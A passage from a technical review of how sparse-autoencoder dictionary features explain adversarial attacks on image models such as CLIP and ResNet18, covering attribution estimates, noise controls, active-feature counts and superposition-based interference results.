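$c_i$ measures how much dictionary feature $i$ contributes to the wrong answer. It is zero if the feature's direction is at right angles to $w_t - w_s$, however much its activation changes. It is positive if a "gibbon" feature rises or a "panda" feature falls, so an attack can succeed by suppressing the source class without activating any target-class feature.

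After the last block, CLIP applies LayerNorm to the CLS token, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then projects the result to give the image vector $I$ and compares $I$ with each caption vector by cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' lengths. Because of these divisions, the effect of one dictionary feature depends on all the others.

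Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, handle this by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the cosine. The product estimates how much the match with a caption would fall if the feature were absent. Let $T$ be the caption vector, $y = \cos(I, T)$ the match, and $\tilde d_j$ the result of passing $d_j$ alone through LayerNorm and the projection. If LayerNorm's own bias is small, then

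$$a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \approx a_j\,\kappa_j\left[\cos(\tilde d_j, T) - y\,\cos(\tilde d_j, I)\right]$$

where $\kappa_j$ is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The first cosine is the Logit Lens, a common shortcut that scores a direction by how well it matches the caption on its own. The second term corrects for the normalisation. If $\tilde d_j$ already points the same way as the image vector, the two terms cancel, since lengthening a vector without turning it leaves every cosine unchanged.

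The formula describes one image and one caption. To apply it to an attack, one can replace $a_j$ with $\Delta a_j$ and subtract the source caption's value from the target's:

$$c_j \approx \Delta a_j\,\kappa_j\left[\cos(\tilde d_j, T_t) - \cos(\tilde d_j, T_s) - (y_t - y_s)\cos(\tilde d_j, I)\right]$$

The correction is close to zero when the image matches both captions about equally well. $\kappa_j$ depends on the length of the activation vector, which the attack can change, so the estimate can differ between the clean and attacked images. Multiplying $c_j$ by CLIP's learned scale converts it into a change in the log odds of one caption over the other.

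Dreyer and colleagues tested their scores on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 photographs of each. They trained TopK SAEs on the last block of several CLIP models, switched off the ten highest-scoring dictionary features of each image one by one, and measured how much the match with the correct caption fell. They also started with every feature off and restored the highest-scoring ones first. On CLIP ViT-L/14, activation times gradient gave the largest fall and the fastest recovery of the six rankings they compared. Ranking by activation alone did much worse, and in the two largest models some of the most active features seemed to contribute nothing to the match or to reduce it. A large $\Delta a_i$ is therefore weak evidence that an attack depends on feature $i$. The tests used only ordinary photographs and the last block, so the accuracy of these scores on adversarial images is unknown.

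### Earlier layers

At an earlier layer, a dictionary feature affects the answer through the layers that follow. The most direct way to measure this effect is activation patching. The researcher runs the clean image, sets one dictionary feature to its value on the attacked image, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the margin. The effects of individual features may not add up to the attack's total effect, because later layers can respond to combinations of features.

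Patching every feature in this way is slow. An image in CLIP ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens, and with roughly 1,000 active entries per token, one layer would need about 50,000 runs. Marks and colleagues describe a faster estimate, attribution patching, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the features together:

$$c_i \approx \Delta a_i \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

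For a linear readout, the derivative is $(w_t - w_s)^\top d_i$, so the estimate matches the exact formula. Elsewhere the estimate is approximate because it assumes the margin changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the attacked one. Marks and colleagues found it accurate in most of their language model but too low in the earliest layers. *SAGE* (2024) points out that it can also fail where the gradient is zero but a larger change would affect the output. Integrated gradients reduce both problems by using gradients at several points between the two activations. Marks and colleagues used ten points, which takes correspondingly more computation.

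These errors could matter more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, because the gradient changes as PGD moves the image and an estimate based only on the clean image ignores those changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating high attribution scores as a shortlist to check by patching or by switching features off. For an attack, one can also compare the sum of the estimated contributions with the actual change in the margin. A large gap means that the estimates are inaccurate, that the leftover contributed to the change, or both.

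### A worked example

In an invented example, three attacks each add 2.0 to the margin. The concentrated attack uses four target-class features that contribute 0.5 each. The diffuse attack uses 200 unrelated features at 0.01 each. The mixed attack uses two target-class features at 0.5 each and 100 unrelated ones at 0.01 each. The leftover contributes nothing in any of them.

The effective number of features measures how widely an attack spreads its effect:

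$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

If $n$ features contribute equally, it equals $n$. If a few dominate, it is close to the number of those few.

| Invented attack | Features that contribute | Effective number | Share of the margin from target-class features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Diffuse | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Mixed | 102 | about 7.8 | 50% |

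All three measures are needed to describe the mixed attack. Its count of 102 suggests diffuse activation, while its effective number of 7.8 suggests that only a handful of features are important. Neither figure shows that half of the effect comes from features of the target class, and an attack on eight texture features would have almost the same effective number. The class labels show the target class's share, but not whether the other half comes from one unrelated feature or a hundred.

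Suppose also that "panda" led by 1.5 before the attack, so that "gibbon" now leads by 0.5. Removing either the two target-class features or the 100 unrelated ones would take away 1.0 and restore "panda". A researcher who tried only one of these removals could easily conclude that the removed features alone had caused the error.

Contributions can also be negative. If 100 features each add 0.05 and 60 others each subtract 0.05, the margin still rises by 2.0, but the absolute contributions total 8.0. The positive and negative totals are therefore worth reporting separately. The effective number also depends on the dictionary. If a larger SAE split each of the concentrated attack's four features into five narrower ones that contribute 0.1 each, the effective number would rise from 4 to 20 with no change in the model.

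### Controls

Any change to an image alters some dictionary features, so an attack needs to be compared with random noise of equal size. The simplest noise moves every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. This shows which changes any noise would cause. But the noise may shift the layer much less than the attack does, and the number of altered features could differ for that reason alone. A second comparison therefore uses stronger noise, scaled so that $\Delta h$ has the same length in both cases.

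Natural images of the target class show how the model ordinarily responds to that class, so they give a baseline for the attack. If an attack raises a "gibbon" feature from 0 to 0.3, the feature has clearly responded, but if real gibbons activate it at 6, the attack has not reproduced the ordinary response. Dreyer and colleagues measure a feature's contributions to a caption over images that belong to the class, then flag a new image if the feature's contribution is more than three standard deviations above the average. They found over 220 cases in which CLIP matched ordinary images to the wrong caption, for reasons such as the two meanings of "crane". The same method would identify features that support "gibbon" far more in an attacked image than in photographs of gibbons.

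The features also need labels before anyone looks at the attacked images. If one feature in a thousand looks gibbon-like by chance, a dictionary of 49,152 features has about 49 such features to find afterwards. A starting point, from Lim and colleagues, is to count the patches in which each feature is active across all images of a class. To justify a gibbon label, the count for gibbons has to be high compared with the counts for other classes, because a feature for leaves may be active in most gibbon photographs and in many others. Preferably, the same should hold on a second set of images. Texture features need labels from clean images too.

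Many dictionary features will remain unlabelled. Dreyer and colleagues found that most features in their ViT-L/14 dictionary had top images with little in common, and that weakly active features were generally harder to interpret. If an attack works through such features, calling them unlabelled is safer than calling them unrelated.

The last control tests whether the dictionary captures the attack. The researcher replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the rest of the model. Clean images should keep their correct labels, and the attack should still succeed. For a targeted attack, this means the model should output the chosen class, not just any wrong one. When Stevinson and colleagues ran this check on CLIP, most attacks still succeeded. If an attack fails after reconstruction, the SAE has left out something the attack depends on, so the dictionary features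 can't fully explain it.

### Different patterns at different depths

An attack can be spread across many features in an early layer and concentrated in a few in a late one. Suppose a late "gibbon" feature receives a small input from each of 200 earlier features. If an attack raises each input by 0.01, the late feature rises by 2.0. The effective number of features is 200 in the early layer and 1 in the late layer. Adding the contributions from the two layers would count the effect twice, because the early changes cause the late one.

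Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found a similar structure on ordinary photographs of birds. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, they traced dictionary features of the final CLS token back to dictionary features of the patch tokens one layer earlier. For each CLS feature, they ranked the patch features by activation times gradient, then pushed the patch tokens along a combination of the highest-ranked features' directions. With more than 32 patch features, this changed the chosen CLS feature more selectively than following the raw gradient did. In one example, the response levelled off at about 128 patch features. The patch features responded to different things, including colour, shape and the presence of an object.

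A single image-level feature can depend on dozens of earlier features even when nobody has attacked the image. If an attack that turns a panda into a "gibbon" causes diffuse activation in an early layer, it may have slightly raised the colour and shape features that real gibbons activate, or it may have used features that play no part in recognising gibbons. To tell which, one can trace the late "gibbon" feature back to the earlier features that contribute to it, once for the attacked panda and once for photographs of real gibbons, and compare the results.

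## Do adversarial images switch on more features than clean ones?

In one published experiment, PGD nearly tripled the number of active dictionary features in the last stage of ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, while FGSM hardly changed it. For CLIP, researchers have compared clean, attacked and noisy images but have not published average counts of active features. It is also unclear how much of an increase to attribute to the attack, because CLIP also activates more dictionary features on scrambled photographs, which were not designed to fool it.

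### Counts in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis predicted that adversarial images would switch on more features because, in their superposition account, false activity that an attack causes in one layer creates more false activity in the next. They trained SAEs on ResNet18 and measured L0, the number of active features, on 100,000 images in each of three conditions. The percentages are changes from the clean mean.

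| Layer of ResNet18 | Clean: mean L0 | FGSM: mean L0 | PGD: mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (+28%) | 40.4 (+12%) |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (+29%) | 42.1 (+28%) |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (+10%) | 75.9 (+23%) |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (+3%) | 101.5 (+39%) |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (+2%) | 351.4 (+179%) |

Images attacked with FGSM activate about ten more dictionary features than clean images at the first convolution, but only two more in the last stage. With PGD, the difference grows from four features to 225. Gorton and Lewis describe the FGSM increase as staying near 1.3 times through stage 3, but their counts give 1.10 times in stage 2 and 1.03 times in stage 3. In September 2025 they fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences between clean and attacked images, and they may have written the description before the fix.

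With 100,000 images per condition, even an increase of two active features is statistically significant. It is easier to judge whether an increase matters by comparing it with the standard deviation across images, which is the published standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{100{,}000}$. In the last stage, the number of active dictionary features has a standard deviation of about 21.5 across clean images. The FGSM increase is a tenth of that, too small to detect in any single image. The PGD increase is more than ten times the standard deviation, so counting active features would probably identify nearly every PGD image in this setup.

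Gorton and Lewis conclude that multi-step attacks exploit interference built up across layers better than single-step attacks do. They note that this is consistent with PGD's generally higher success rate.

The team trained both ReLU and TopK SAEs but doesn't say which kind produced the counts. It was almost certainly the ReLU kind, because a TopK SAE would have produced three identical columns. Also, the largest $k$ in the paper's other ResNet18 tests is 32, which is below every clean mean in the table.

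The size of the dictionaries is uncertain too. Each has eight times as many entries as its layer has dimensions, but the paper lists widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has widths of 64 to 512. The last-stage dictionary therefore has either 4,096 or 16,384 entries, and PGD images activate an average of 8.6% of them in the first case or 2.1% in the second. The comparison between the three conditions is valid either way, because they all use the same dictionary.

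### Does the increase come from interference?

Gorton and Lewis report no random-noise control, perturbation budget or success rate for either attack. The lack of a noise control is the most serious omission, because almost any disturbance could raise the L0 (the number of active features) of a ReLU SAE. Nearly all features are inactive on a clean image, so far more can turn on than off.

This effect can be large. If a dictionary has 4,096 entries with 126 active, a meaningless disturbance that turns off 20% of the active entries and turns on 5% of the others removes about 25 and adds about 199, raising L0 from 126 to about 300. These percentages are invented, but they show that L0 can more than double even when the disturbance has nothing to do with the target class or with interference.

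FGSM can serve as a rough control for the effect of added noise. It changes nearly every pixel value by the full perturbation budget, so if both attacks had the same budget, FGSM changed the pixels at least as much as PGD did. The extra dictionary features that FGSM images activate are mostly in the early layers, where a reaction to noise would be expected, and almost none remain by the last stage. Noise alone is therefore a poor explanation for the PGD result, although random noise would be a fairer test because FGSM is itself an attack.

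The spread between images also suggests that the early layers respond to noise. In stage 1, the standard deviation of L0 is about 6.2 for clean images and only 2.6 under PGD. A clean photograph may have large plain areas, such as sky, that activate few dictionary features. A perturbation adds fine detail everywhere, which would make attacked images more alike in how many features they activate. Gorton and Lewis don't discuss this pattern, and other explanations are possible.

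The FGSM result doesn't rule out the possibility that PGD simply pushes the last-stage activations much further. PGD can continue to raise the loss long after the label has changed. Its final activations may be so far from those of ordinary photographs that a dictionary trained on such photographs needs hundreds of extra features to reconstruct them. In that case, L0 would measure distance from the training data, and interference would be only one of several possible causes of the increase. A control using noise strong enough to move the last-stage activations as far as PGD does would separate these explanations.

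The missing success rates also make the increase hard to interpret. If FGSM fooled the network on most images, then a wrong answer doesn't require more active dictionary features in the last stage, and the 225 extra features under PGD are a side effect of an attack stronger than necessary. If FGSM mostly failed, the table compares a failed attack with a successful one, and the extra features may well be part of how PGD works. The interference account depends much more on the second case, but the published results don't show which is true.

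### The CLIP comparison

The closest comparison for CLIP is in an appendix to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), which is another version of their work on superposition in toy models. They used the public 49,152-entry Prisma SAEs and a CLIP ViT-B/32 model that classifies about 70% of ImageNet images correctly without task-specific training.

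The experiment used 10,000 pairs, each with an original image and a successful attack on it within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The experiment also included images with random noise as a control, which the ResNet18 experiment lacks.

Before comparing dictionary features, the team checked whether attacks survive the SAE's reconstruction. They inserted the SAE at one layer at a time and measured accuracy:

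| Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean, reconstructed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attacked, reconstructed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Noisy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Noisy, reconstructed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The figures are 1.00 and 0.00 because the team chose only pairs in which the model got the original right and the attacked version wrong. Random noise did little harm, so a faint disturbance alone is not enough to make this model fail.

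The reassuring results for layers 2, 5 and 8 may come from a weak test, because Stevinson and colleagues don't specify which tokens they replaced. If they replaced only the CLS token at layer 2, the attack would have remained intact in the 49 patch tokens, and later attention steps could have passed it back to the CLS token. The attack would then have succeeded no matter what the SAE had lost.

Layer 11 has no such alternative route, because it is the last of the twelve layers (Prisma numbers them from 0) and CLIP computes the image vector from that layer's CLS token alone. The reconstruction turned a right answer wrong for 14 of every 100 clean images and restored the right answer for 11 of every 100 attacked images. The team calls the restoration a slight "de-attacking" effect and suggests that SAEs might filter out some adversarial noise.

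The 11 recoveries may have a simpler explanation. An attack may move an image only just across the boundary between two classes, so that any small change could restore the original class. The SAE's reconstruction error is such a change, and at layer 11 it is large enough to alter the prediction for one clean image in seven. Testing random changes of the same length would show whether the SAE removes something specific to attacks. If random changes also recovered about 11 images in 100, filtering would not be needed to explain the result.

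The model still misclassified the other 89 images, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it gave the same wrong answers as before. Since the reconstruction causes errors on clean images, it may have caused some of these errors too. Most attacks seem to survive in the layer-11 dictionary features, but the exact share is unknown.

### What the CLIP study measured

With this check done, Stevinson and colleagues compared the dictionary features of clean, attacked and noisy images in several ways. They counted the active ones in each image, the ones that two versions of an image had in common, and the distinct ones that appeared anywhere in a set of images. They also compared average activation strengths and computed the Jaccard similarity between the set $A$ of dictionary features active on the original and the set $B$ active on the altered image:

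$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity can detect a change that L0 misses. Suppose a clean image and its attacked version each activate 500 dictionary features but share only 300. L0 is 500 for both, but their Jaccard similarity is 300/700, or 0.43, because the attack has replaced 200 features. If a noisy version also activates 500 features and shares 450 with the clean image, its similarity is 450/550, or 0.82. In this hypothetical case, the attack activates the same number of features as the noise but replaces four times as many of the clean image's features.

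The team counted a dictionary feature as active if its activation exceeded a threshold, and ran the analysis at both 0.1 and 0.001. Using both thresholds is a sensible way to look for diffuse activation. For example, if an attack raised one target-class feature from 0 to 0.5 and 200 unrelated features from 0 to 0.02, the count would rise by 1 at the higher threshold and by 201 at the lower one.

However, the published CLIP results are histograms without averages, so there is no number to compare with the 126 and 351 for ResNet18. An estimate made by eye from the bars would look more precise than it is. The team calls the work preliminary and presents it as a feasibility test, not as conclusive findings.

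Stevinson and colleagues don't name the type of SAE they used, which is one of the facts needed to turn the histograms into numbers. One of Prisma's TopK SAEs for CLS tokens would cap the number of active features at 64. The ReLU versions average between about 390 and 710 on clean images at the four layers in the table, with plenty of room for an increase.

The team describes the patch results as coming from the mean of the patch tokens, and averaging dilutes local changes. If an attack altered only one of the 49 patches, the mean would move by one forty-ninth as much as that patch did. An attack could therefore activate many new dictionary features in a few patches and leave the count for the mean almost unchanged. PGD alters the whole image, so the dilution may be mild, but counting features in individual patches would show whether it is.

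### Do unfamiliar images have the same effect?

Even if adversarial images clearly switched on more features in CLIP, we would still need to compare them with unfamiliar images that nobody designed to deceive the model. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) studied such images in another CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on 1.4 billion captioned images, to see how the model responds when the input contains little or no meaning.

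In their most extreme test, they gave CLIP 1.3 million images of random noise and trained an SAE at each layer on the resulting activations alone. They then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP and, for each dictionary feature in a random sample, found the 16 photographs that activated it most strongly. They called a feature interpretable if the labels of those 16 photographs were close in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between their CLIP text vectors. Many of the sampled features met this threshold.

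Some dictionary features could also control the model's answer. To test this, the team added a feature's direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs, at a strength chosen by searching over a range. A feature passed only if the model's answer for all 32 changed to the label that the feature seemed to represent. A smaller but noticeable share passed, mainly in the early and middle layers.

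So the activations that CLIP produces for noise vary along some of the same directions that it uses for real objects. If an attacked image activates a few recognisable but irrelevant dictionary features, they may have no role in the attack, since CLIP can produce meaningful-looking activity from static. The test doesn't show, though, that a noise image activates a "dog" direction as strongly as a photo of a dog does. The noise dictionaries also aren't very repeatable. When Suresh and colleagues retrained them with different random seeds and settings, two dictionaries shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% around layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers.

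Scrambled photographs provide more relevant evidence about L0. The team cut photographs into patches, shuffled the patches and measured L0 with ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on intact photographs. L0 was higher than for intact photographs, and it rose more when the patches were smaller. The increase was largest in the middle layers. Text models behaved the same way when the team shuffled the order of short runs of words.

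Suresh and colleagues interpret the increase as the model imposing familiar concepts on input that has lost its structure. Part of the increase could also come from the SAE, which was trained to reconstruct activations from intact photographs using few entries and may need more entries for activations unlike those it was trained on. Both explanations apply equally well to adversarial images, and neither involves an attacker exploiting interference.

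Scrambling is a much cruder change than an attack, because it visibly breaks a photograph into pieces, whereas an attacked panda still has its outline, parts and background in the right places. Scrambling increases the number of active features most in CLIP's middle layers, while PGD does so most in ResNet18's last stage. This might mean that the two effects have different causes, or only that a transformer and a convolutional network process strange images differently. Running PGD and patch shuffling on the same CLIP model with the same SAEs would distinguish between these explanations, and would take fairly little work because the dictionaries are public.

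### Attacked images resist small amounts of noise

There is some evidence that an attacked image is more than a strange one. In CLIP, its final image vector is unusually stable. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise $n$ to clean and attacked images and measured how far the image vector $f(x)$ moved relative to its length:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x + n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

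They averaged $\tau$ over 100 images from each of 16 datasets, using PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255. Under weak noise, attacked images moved less than clean ones, which the team calls "false stability". As the noise grew, clean images moved steadily further, while attacked images began to move disproportionately far. A 2021 study by Boxi Wu and colleagues reported the opposite, that attacked images are more sensitive to small noise than clean ones, but its defence was for models trained to resist attacks.

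Xing and colleagues use the effect to detect possible adversarial images. Their defence adds a little noise to each incoming image and checks $\tau$. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, a threshold they chose by looking at clean images, the defence treats the image as suspicious and pushes its vector away from where it started. If $\tau$ is higher, the defence makes no change beyond the added noise.

Their explanation starts from the fact that weak noise $n$ moves the image vector by approximately $\|J(x)\,n\|$, where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each entry of the vector changes with each pixel value. PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Random noise has no preferred direction, so very little of it lies along that one. They infer that the image PGD produces should be insensitive to noise.

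The argument is suggestive, but it doesn't explain why $J$ should have a weaker effect at the attacked image, since random noise has only a tiny component along the steepest direction at a clean image too. A local peak in the loss would explain why weak noise barely changes the loss, but the image vector has hundreds of entries and can move in ways that don't affect the loss. Another possibility is that the attack lengthens the image vector, which would lower $\tau$, as defined, even if the vector moved just as far as before. Whatever the explanation, the measured pattern held across the 16 datasets.

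The finding suggests that adding weak noise and discarding the dictionary features that disappear may not separate an attack's effects from real image content. On a clean photograph, this would be a reasonable test of whether a feature depends on a fragile coincidence in the pixels. On an attacked image, however, the features that the attack switched on might survive weak noise at least as well as those for the panda. This is a guess, because Xing and colleagues measured only the final image vector and not the dictionary features behind it, but stronger noise would be the safer choice.

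## Do attacks switch on the features of the target class?

Attacks mostly do switch on the target class's features in the last layers of a network, as expected, since a targeted attack could hardly succeed otherwise. Before anyone trained SAEs on vision models, researchers had found single neurons for the target class firing on attacked images that contain no such object. The effect on earlier layers and on CLIP's dictionary features is much less clear, and there seems to be no published count of how many target-class features switch on under targeted attacks on CLIP.

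### A bird neuron that ignores birds

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, attacked each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set ten times, once for each of the ten classes to which the models assigned the lowest probabilities. They computed each attack on three classifiers together so that it would not be specific to one. Then, for every neuron, they collected the 1% of clean images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most, or 500 clean images and 5,000 attacked ones.

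One neuron late in the classifier VGG-16 responded to bird heads in clean photographs. In attacked images, its activation followed the model's prediction rather than the content of the picture. It responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the model now classified as birds, but did not respond to attacked photographs of real birds.

The same pattern appeared across many neurons. The team compared the classes of each neuron's top clean images with the original and target classes of its top attacked images. The more a neuron specialised in a few related classes, the more closely its clean-image classes matched the target classes and the less they matched the original ones. In the last convolutional layer, attacked images were also 20% to 27% closer to clean images of the target class than images of the original class normally are.

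Dong and colleagues conclude that such neurons don't really detect objects. Another possibility, consistent with the non-robust feature account, is that the neuron detects a pattern that real birds have and that the attack adds without people noticing. Interference could also make the neuron fire. In addition, a neuron's top 1% shows which attacked images excite it most, not how often an attack aimed at "bird" excites the bird neuron. The top images could look the same even if most attacks reached "bird" without exciting that neuron.

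### Raising the target or lowering the source

An attack can change the answer by raising the target class, by lowering the original one, or both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance between the two in each part of a picture. They removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13-pixel square at a time, then recorded how far the true class's score recovered, $d_0$, and how far the target's score fell, $d_t$. The comparison is

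$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

If $r$ is above 1, the square did at least twice as much to promote the target as to suppress the true class. If it is below −1, the reverse holds. In a badger image that the model misclassified as a computer, most squares mainly promoted "computer". For a flatworm image, the team confined the perturbation to the region that had made the model recognise the flatworm. The attack then needed a peak distortion of 1.2 instead of 0.25 to reach its target, "knot", which suggests that attacking the evidence for the true class is an inefficient way to produce a chosen wrong answer.

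Xu and colleagues also looked at units inside ResNet-152, which they labelled by comparing where each unit fires with outlines people drew around objects, parts, colours and textures. When an attack changed the network's prediction from table lamp to couch, a lamp unit near the output weakened and a sofa unit strengthened. When another changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, an airplane unit weakened and a beach unit strengthened. An early unit for "blue" stayed active throughout the second attack, perhaps because sky and sea are both blue.

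Those are only two examples. In a larger test, the units whose responses changed most had clearer meanings than randomly chosen units, especially in deep layers, but the attacks were untargeted, so there was no target class to look for. Both tests also considered only the top 5% of each unit's responses, so they would have missed diffuse activation.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to using a dictionary. They made 42,000 targeted attacks on five convolutional networks, using eight ImageNet classes. They then used matrix factorisation, an older relative of the SAE, to split the perturbations' effects in late layers into components. Only some components were responsible for an attack's success. For a given target class, these components were similar across original classes and attack methods.

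Attacks aimed at "banana" share directions inside the network, but that doesn't show that real bananas activate the same directions. A component found in attacked images could be the network's ordinary representation of bananas, or a direction that raises the banana score but that no photograph activates. The choice of layers also complicates the question, because the team looked for components in the deep layers, where any successful attack has to resemble its target somehow. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations fell steadily through the layers, to nearly 0.2 at the end of ResNet-50 under PGD.

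### The best perturbation, with a proof

Stevinson and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by using class directions instead of neurons or dictionary features. A classifier computes the score of class $c$ from the activation vector $h$ as $z_c = w_c^\top h$, where $w_c$ is the class direction. What $w_c$ represents is therefore known, and there is no reconstruction error.

Their formula for the best perturbation, $\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, has a short proof for a linear network, where $h = W_e x$. If $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, the margin of class $k$ over class $j$ becomes

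$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e (x + \delta) = (w_k - w_j)^\top W_e x + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The attacker controls only the last term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\delta^\top g \le \|\delta\|_2\,\|g\|_2 \le \varepsilon \|g\|_2$$

and for nonzero $g$ the two sides are equal only when $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, so the best perturbation is proportional to $g$. The proof covers one pair of classes. In a targeted attack, class $k$ must also beat every other class, and a third class that lies between $j$ and $k$ can change the best route.

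If $v_i$ is the column of $W_e$ for input $i$, an attack from class $j$ to class $k$ changes that input in proportion to $v_i^\top(w_k - w_j)$. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where each class uses the same direction for writing and reading. Class 1 points along $(1, 0)$ and class 2 along $(0, 1)$. If class 3 points along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, its product is zero, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change its input. If class 3 points along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, its product is $-\sqrt{2}$, while the products for classes 1 and 2 are −1 and 1. The attack then changes the input for class 3 most, even though it is meant to affect only classes 1 and 2, so judging by the size of the changes alone would wrongly single out class 3 as the class that matters.

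The synthetic experiments support this. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When the team forced one class to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect its inputs. In a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In a five-dimensional layer, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5% over the same increase in classes.

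### Attack profiles in image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a bottleneck, a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. They then compared two lists of numbers, each with one entry per class. The input profile records how far the perturbation pushes each class score, to a first approximation:

$$a_c = \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \delta$$

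The latent profile comes from the weights alone. For an attack from source class $s$ to target class $t$, it is

$$r_c = w_c^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

An attack counted as a success if the predicted class changed, so the "target" seems to be whichever class the model predicted afterwards.

The team measured the correlation between the two profiles across all classes except the source $s$ and the target $t$, because those two entries would produce a high correlation on their own. A successful attack raises the target's score relative to the source's, and the latent profile is by construction positive for the target and negative for the source. Suppose both profiles are 1 for the target and −1 for the source, with unrelated values of about ±0.1 for the other eight classes. The correlation would be about 0.96 over all ten classes and about zero over those eight.

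Because of this exclusion, the results show whether the other classes change as interference predicts, but not whether the target class rises. The table gives the average correlation for a budget of 2/255. Each column is the width of the bottleneck divided by the number of classes, so 0.2 means two dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
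| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

One of the CIFAR-10 attacks made a model with a two-dimensional bottleneck misclassify a truck as a car. The perturbation raised "car", but it also raised "ship" and lowered "horse", which have no obvious connection to that mistake. The latent profile predicts both changes. The attack moves the activation vector along $w_{\text{car}} - w_{\text{truck}}$, so a class rises if its direction overlaps more with "car" than with "truck", and falls if it overlaps less. To use invented numbers, if "ship" overlapped 0.5 with "car" and 0.2 with "truck", its entry in the profile would be +0.3, while overlaps of 0.1 and 0.4 would give "horse" an entry of −0.3. The rise in "ship" therefore doesn't mean that the perturbation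 contains anything ship-like.

It also doesn't mean that the attack needed to change "ship". All the scores are computed from the same vector $h$. Let $q$ be the first-order approximation to the shift in $h$ that the perturbation causes. Then $a_c = w_c^\top q$, and the two profiles match whenever $q$ points along $w_t - w_s$. The correlation tests whether attacks push $h$ fairly directly from one class towards the other. The changes in "ship" and "horse" are side effects of that push. In the synthetic network, by contrast, the attacker changes the inputs of uninvolved classes because this helps move the margin.

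The correlation of 0.61 for CIFAR-100 is better evidence of a real pattern than the 0.89 for CIFAR-10, because even a random shift that favors the target would give a high correlation in two dimensions. Any shift that raises the target relative to the source lies within 90° of $w_t - w_s$. If the class directions are evenly spread and the shift is otherwise random, the expected correlation is around 0.6 or 0.7 in the two dimensions used for CIFAR-10, and only about 0.2 in the 20 used for CIFAR-100. These baselines are rough, and running the same calculation on random shifts through the trained networks would give better ones.

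The trend also holds in other settings. On CIFAR-10, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50 as the bottleneck widens, and from 0.70 to 0.15 in MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. The ResNet-50 result is useful because that model classifies 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly at the narrowest width, whereas the vision transformer classifies only 58.7% correctly. A stronger attack weakens the trend. The vision transformer's correlation falls from 0.89 in two dimensions to 0.16 in ten at a budget of 2/255, but only from 0.78 to 0.30 at 8/255.

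### Without a bottleneck

Real classifiers rarely have a two-dimensional layer, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with no bottleneck and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. More weight decay led the network to use fewer of its 384 dimensions, as estimated by the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

| Weight decay | Dimensions in use | Correlation |
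|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

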